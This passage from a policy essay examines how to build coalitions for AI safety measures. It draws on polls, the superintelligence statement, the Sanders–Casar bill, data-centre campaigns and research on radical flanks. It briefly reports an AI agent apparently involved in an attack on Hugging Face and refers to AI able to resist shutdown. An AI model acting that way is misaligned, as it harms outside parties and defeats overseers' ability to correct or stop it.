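| Wants justice for people harmed now | Company liability | Sums about future generations | A civil-rights lawyer or trade unionist | Weak |
| Refuses to use AI | Company liability or a ban | "Come and help test the models" | Someone who also refuses | Weak |
| Welcomes AI as a successor | Research on what a successor would value | "Humans must always be in charge" | Unclear | None |
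| Is afraid to speak at work | Whistleblower protection | "If you meant it, you would resign" | A former colleague | Moderate: research on silence, but little on engineers |

Outside testing probably has the widest appeal. An engineer can want someone else to check a company's claims, good or bad, without believing them. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from online panels, in which 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. The institute favours regulation, but it included a counterargument in most of its questions. Open-source developers like Mirela would need an exemption for small models, because none of her volunteers could pay for an audit.

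Incident reporting would require a company to tell a regulator, and perhaps its competitors, when a system does something dangerous. People can support it even if they disagree about what the incidents mean. Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangerous behaviour to show up gradually, while Ajeya Cotra fears that July's attack on Hugging Face might be the last clear warning. On either view, somebody needs to notice and report the next incident. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board weeks before the attack, and under a good reporting rule people outside the company might have heard about it in time to ask questions.

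Supporters of whistleblower protections need to agree on even less, since a defender of open source and a trade unionist can both want employees to be free to report a danger. In the June survey, 70% of Republicans supported these protections. But they only help if employees have noticed something and someone acts on their reports.

Making AI companies liable for damage their agents do to outsiders works like a bet between people who disagree about the risk. A company that is sure its agents are harmless should expect to pay almost nothing. But liability is the weakest deterrent for the worst outcomes, because a company worth $2 trillion can lose only $2 trillion, even if its mistake does ten times that much damage, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Fines for near misses would help because they can be collected before a catastrophe happens.

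Almost anyone can support research funding, so it is the demand most easily diluted. A pause is specific and would directly affect the most capable models, but it repels people who see progress as a duty, and it gives fatalists and people who expect China to race ahead an easy reason to oppose it. Solution aversion may also lead some who dislike a pause to doubt the danger. A campaign that asks for testing now and reserves a pause for models that fail would lose fewer of these people.

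### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

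The statement lists several concerns, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, and signatories can choose among them. Bannon and Rice could sign it without agreeing about much else, which makes it a good example of an incompletely theorised agreement.

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, objected that nobody could turn such vague wording into policy. This is a fair objection because the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus or how to measure public support. Stix and Maas had warned about agreements of this kind. A more exact text would have had to specify who enforces the ban and against whom, and would probably have lost Bannon's or Rice's signature.

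The table only partly fits this result. The statement drew famous people from both political sides, but many of its best-known technical supporters, such as Hinton and Bengio, had been warning about AI for years. It probably did little to attract people like Dorota, who could dismiss it as another celebrity petition about science fiction.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar put a similar demand into a bill in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would ban AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules. The bill has not become law.

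Opponents say the ban is too broad. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise today's AI, because it also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Going by the table, engineers who defend open source or see progress as a duty would have their own reasons to refuse. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban might win over engineers who like today's models but don't want them designing their successors unsupervised.

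Data for Progress, a polling firm that works mostly for progressive causes, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, 25% opposed it, and support among Republicans was 63%. The results came out the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning probably came too late to affect them.

The AI Policy Institute's June survey suggests that majority is less solid than it looks. When asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 66% of voters chose standards and 21% chose the ban. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. So at least four in ten chose a temporary ban over no regulation but did not choose it over safety standards. Many people who say yes to Sanders and Casar may therefore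 be satisfied with much less.

### Campaigns against data centres

Opponents of data centres have built the broadest coalitions, and most of their members joined because of worries about water, electricity bills, noise and jobs rather than AI risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. In Michigan, William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won a Democratic nomination for Congress partly by speaking to voters' fears about data centres. Common Dreams quotes him linking data centres to AI risk. He wants a pause on both AI models and data centre construction, and says even a 5% chance of a bioweapon or a rogue AI hacker is too great.

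People who want the construction work, including many building unions, refuse to join. Engineers who like AI and think their town should have the tax revenue presumably refuse too.

These campaigns give fatalists a quick and visible result, which AI safety usually can't. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its demand for water in a desert. But the developer kept pursuing the project outside the city's control, with a design that used less water. A campaign only about water can win this way without making any AI model safer.

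Opposition to data centres also depends on the alternative. In the June survey, 57% preferred no local data centre to one with no rules for its AI. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI had to meet safety, security and transparency rules, with protections such as retraining for workers. Around a fifth of voters therefore seem to oppose data centres partly because the AI in them is unregulated. AI safety campaigners could reasonably ask these voters to support a demand for testing, but it would probably be of little interest to people who oppose data centres because their wells are running dry.

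### Large majorities and small crowds

American polls have found large majorities in favour of caution about AI since at least 2025, when Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) was published that October, three days before the superintelligence statement. The institute had an obvious interest in the result and gave participants a short description of superhuman AI before asking about it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which presents an AP-NORC poll, report results from organisations that don't campaign on AI and that sample at random.

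| Sponsor and date | People asked | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
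| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too quickly, about a quarter at the right pace, 8% too slowly |

The figures for February and September look almost the same, although the hacks, Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown all came in between. Excluding unsure respondents, 75% told Pew "too quickly" in February. The polls used different wording, but they give no sign that the summer's events made more Americans think AI was moving too fast.

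CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry about models acting on their own to harm people. People who think AI is moving too fast may mainly fear for their jobs, though. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), a majority expected AI to take away jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

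Some members of the public are fatalistic too. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his work. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. About half of the people in the Future of Life Institute's poll expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, though most of them did not want this.

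Protests have been tiny by comparison. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reported hundreds of marchers outside the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people at a rally on 17 September, nine days after Coxon resigned. *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (KQED, 2026) covered a nationwide protest in October. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported around 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds at a London march on 5 December, where Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug also demanded a halt to data centre expansion.

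If 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, about 170 million people hold that view, and one in 10,000 of them would make a crowd of 17,000.

Most people who sympathise with any cause stay at home, so the gap doesn't show that the answers to pollsters were insincere. The sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a Dutch community before a huge peace demonstration in The Hague in 1983. About three-quarters of the residents sympathised, but only a few per cent went. Nobody had tried to recruit about a fifth of the sympathisers, most of the rest didn't want to go, and many who did want to go never got there. Some of the 170 million might turn out if somebody they knew asked them.

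None of these polls singles out engineers, and a random sample of adults contains few of them. The polls show that politicians could support AI regulation without defying public opinion, but not which of the demands in the table would bring Hanneke or Dorota into a coalition.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Engineers who want outside testing may worry that protesters demanding a total ban will make everyone concerned about AI look extreme. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. Radicals might discredit the whole cause or make the moderates look reasonable.

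In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg report two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group and another group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group was described the same way each time, but it seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

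A real campaign produced a similar result. In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, mostly among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies didn't measurably change.

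So a moderate AI safety group probably won't lose public support because other people march peacefully for a ban. It also shouldn't expect the Sanders and Casar bill to make testing popular, because a bold demand wasn't enough to win support for moderates in the experiments. Nothing in this research justifies violence, which would hurt people to gain another organisation slightly more sympathy. Engineers may react differently from the public. If protesters vandalised an AI company's office, its employees might stop raising concerns for fear of seeming to side with the protesters.

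Research on climate change supports giving people different reasons for the same action. Paul Bain and colleagues (2016) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. Those who expected climate action to bring scientific and economic progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act, even if they weren't convinced that climate change was real. But when Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) gave Americans different justifications for climate policy in experiments, it did little to increase support. An engineer who already thinks outside testing would improve software might join an alignment coalition for that reason, but describing testing as good engineering may not persuade one who doesn't.

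### Partisan capture

In 2008 Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a Republican former speaker, appeared together in a television advertisement and agreed that the country should act on climate change. A few years later, while running for president, Gingrich called the advertisement one of the stupidest things he had ever done. Once an issue becomes associated with one party, supporters of the other have to break with their own side to join a coalition around it.

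AI hasn't become a partisan issue in the United States. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who worked on the Annenberg survey, called the lack of polarisation "particularly striking" when Americans disagree along party lines about almost everything else. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

But there are signs that the parties are moving apart on AI. According to YouGov (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans around the end of May thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In late September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so. The two pollsters recruit people differently, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, it came after a summer in which Trump opposed a slowdown and a well-known socialist proposed a ban. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence,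 but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans trusted AI to act in the public interest. If Democrats are now the more worried party, people may be starting to take their views of AI from their politicians.

Campaigners could slow this down by finding sponsors from both parties before they announce a bill. The demands they emphasise matter too. In the June survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties differed much more about environmental harm and competition with China. Before tying AI safety to the environmental case against data centres, a coalition should estimate how many climate activists it might gain and how many conservatives it might lose.

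### Fatalists or people already concerned?

Suppose an organiser has 100 hours to recruit engineers. One in five of those already worried about AI risk agrees to help after an hour's conversation, while one in ten fatalists agrees after three hours. She could recruit 20 worried engineers or about three fatalists. These figures are invented, but the result would reverse only if fatalists were surprisingly easy to persuade.

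Organisers also seem to have plenty of worried people left to ask, since the UCL survey suggests that thousands of AI researchers already put existential risk first. Some, like the researchers in Vael Gates's interviews who were open to alignment work, may only need more information or a specific research question. Organisers can supply those more easily than they can change someone's view of the future.

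Fatalists still deserve some of the organiser's time. Unlike Hanneke, they already accept that the danger is real, and Joaquín runs a start-up whose employees might follow him. Her best evidence that he could make a difference would be a success other people had already achieved. If a reporting law led a company to disclose a dangerous failure and fix it, she could show him the disclosure and ask him to help extend the law to the companies it doesn't yet cover.
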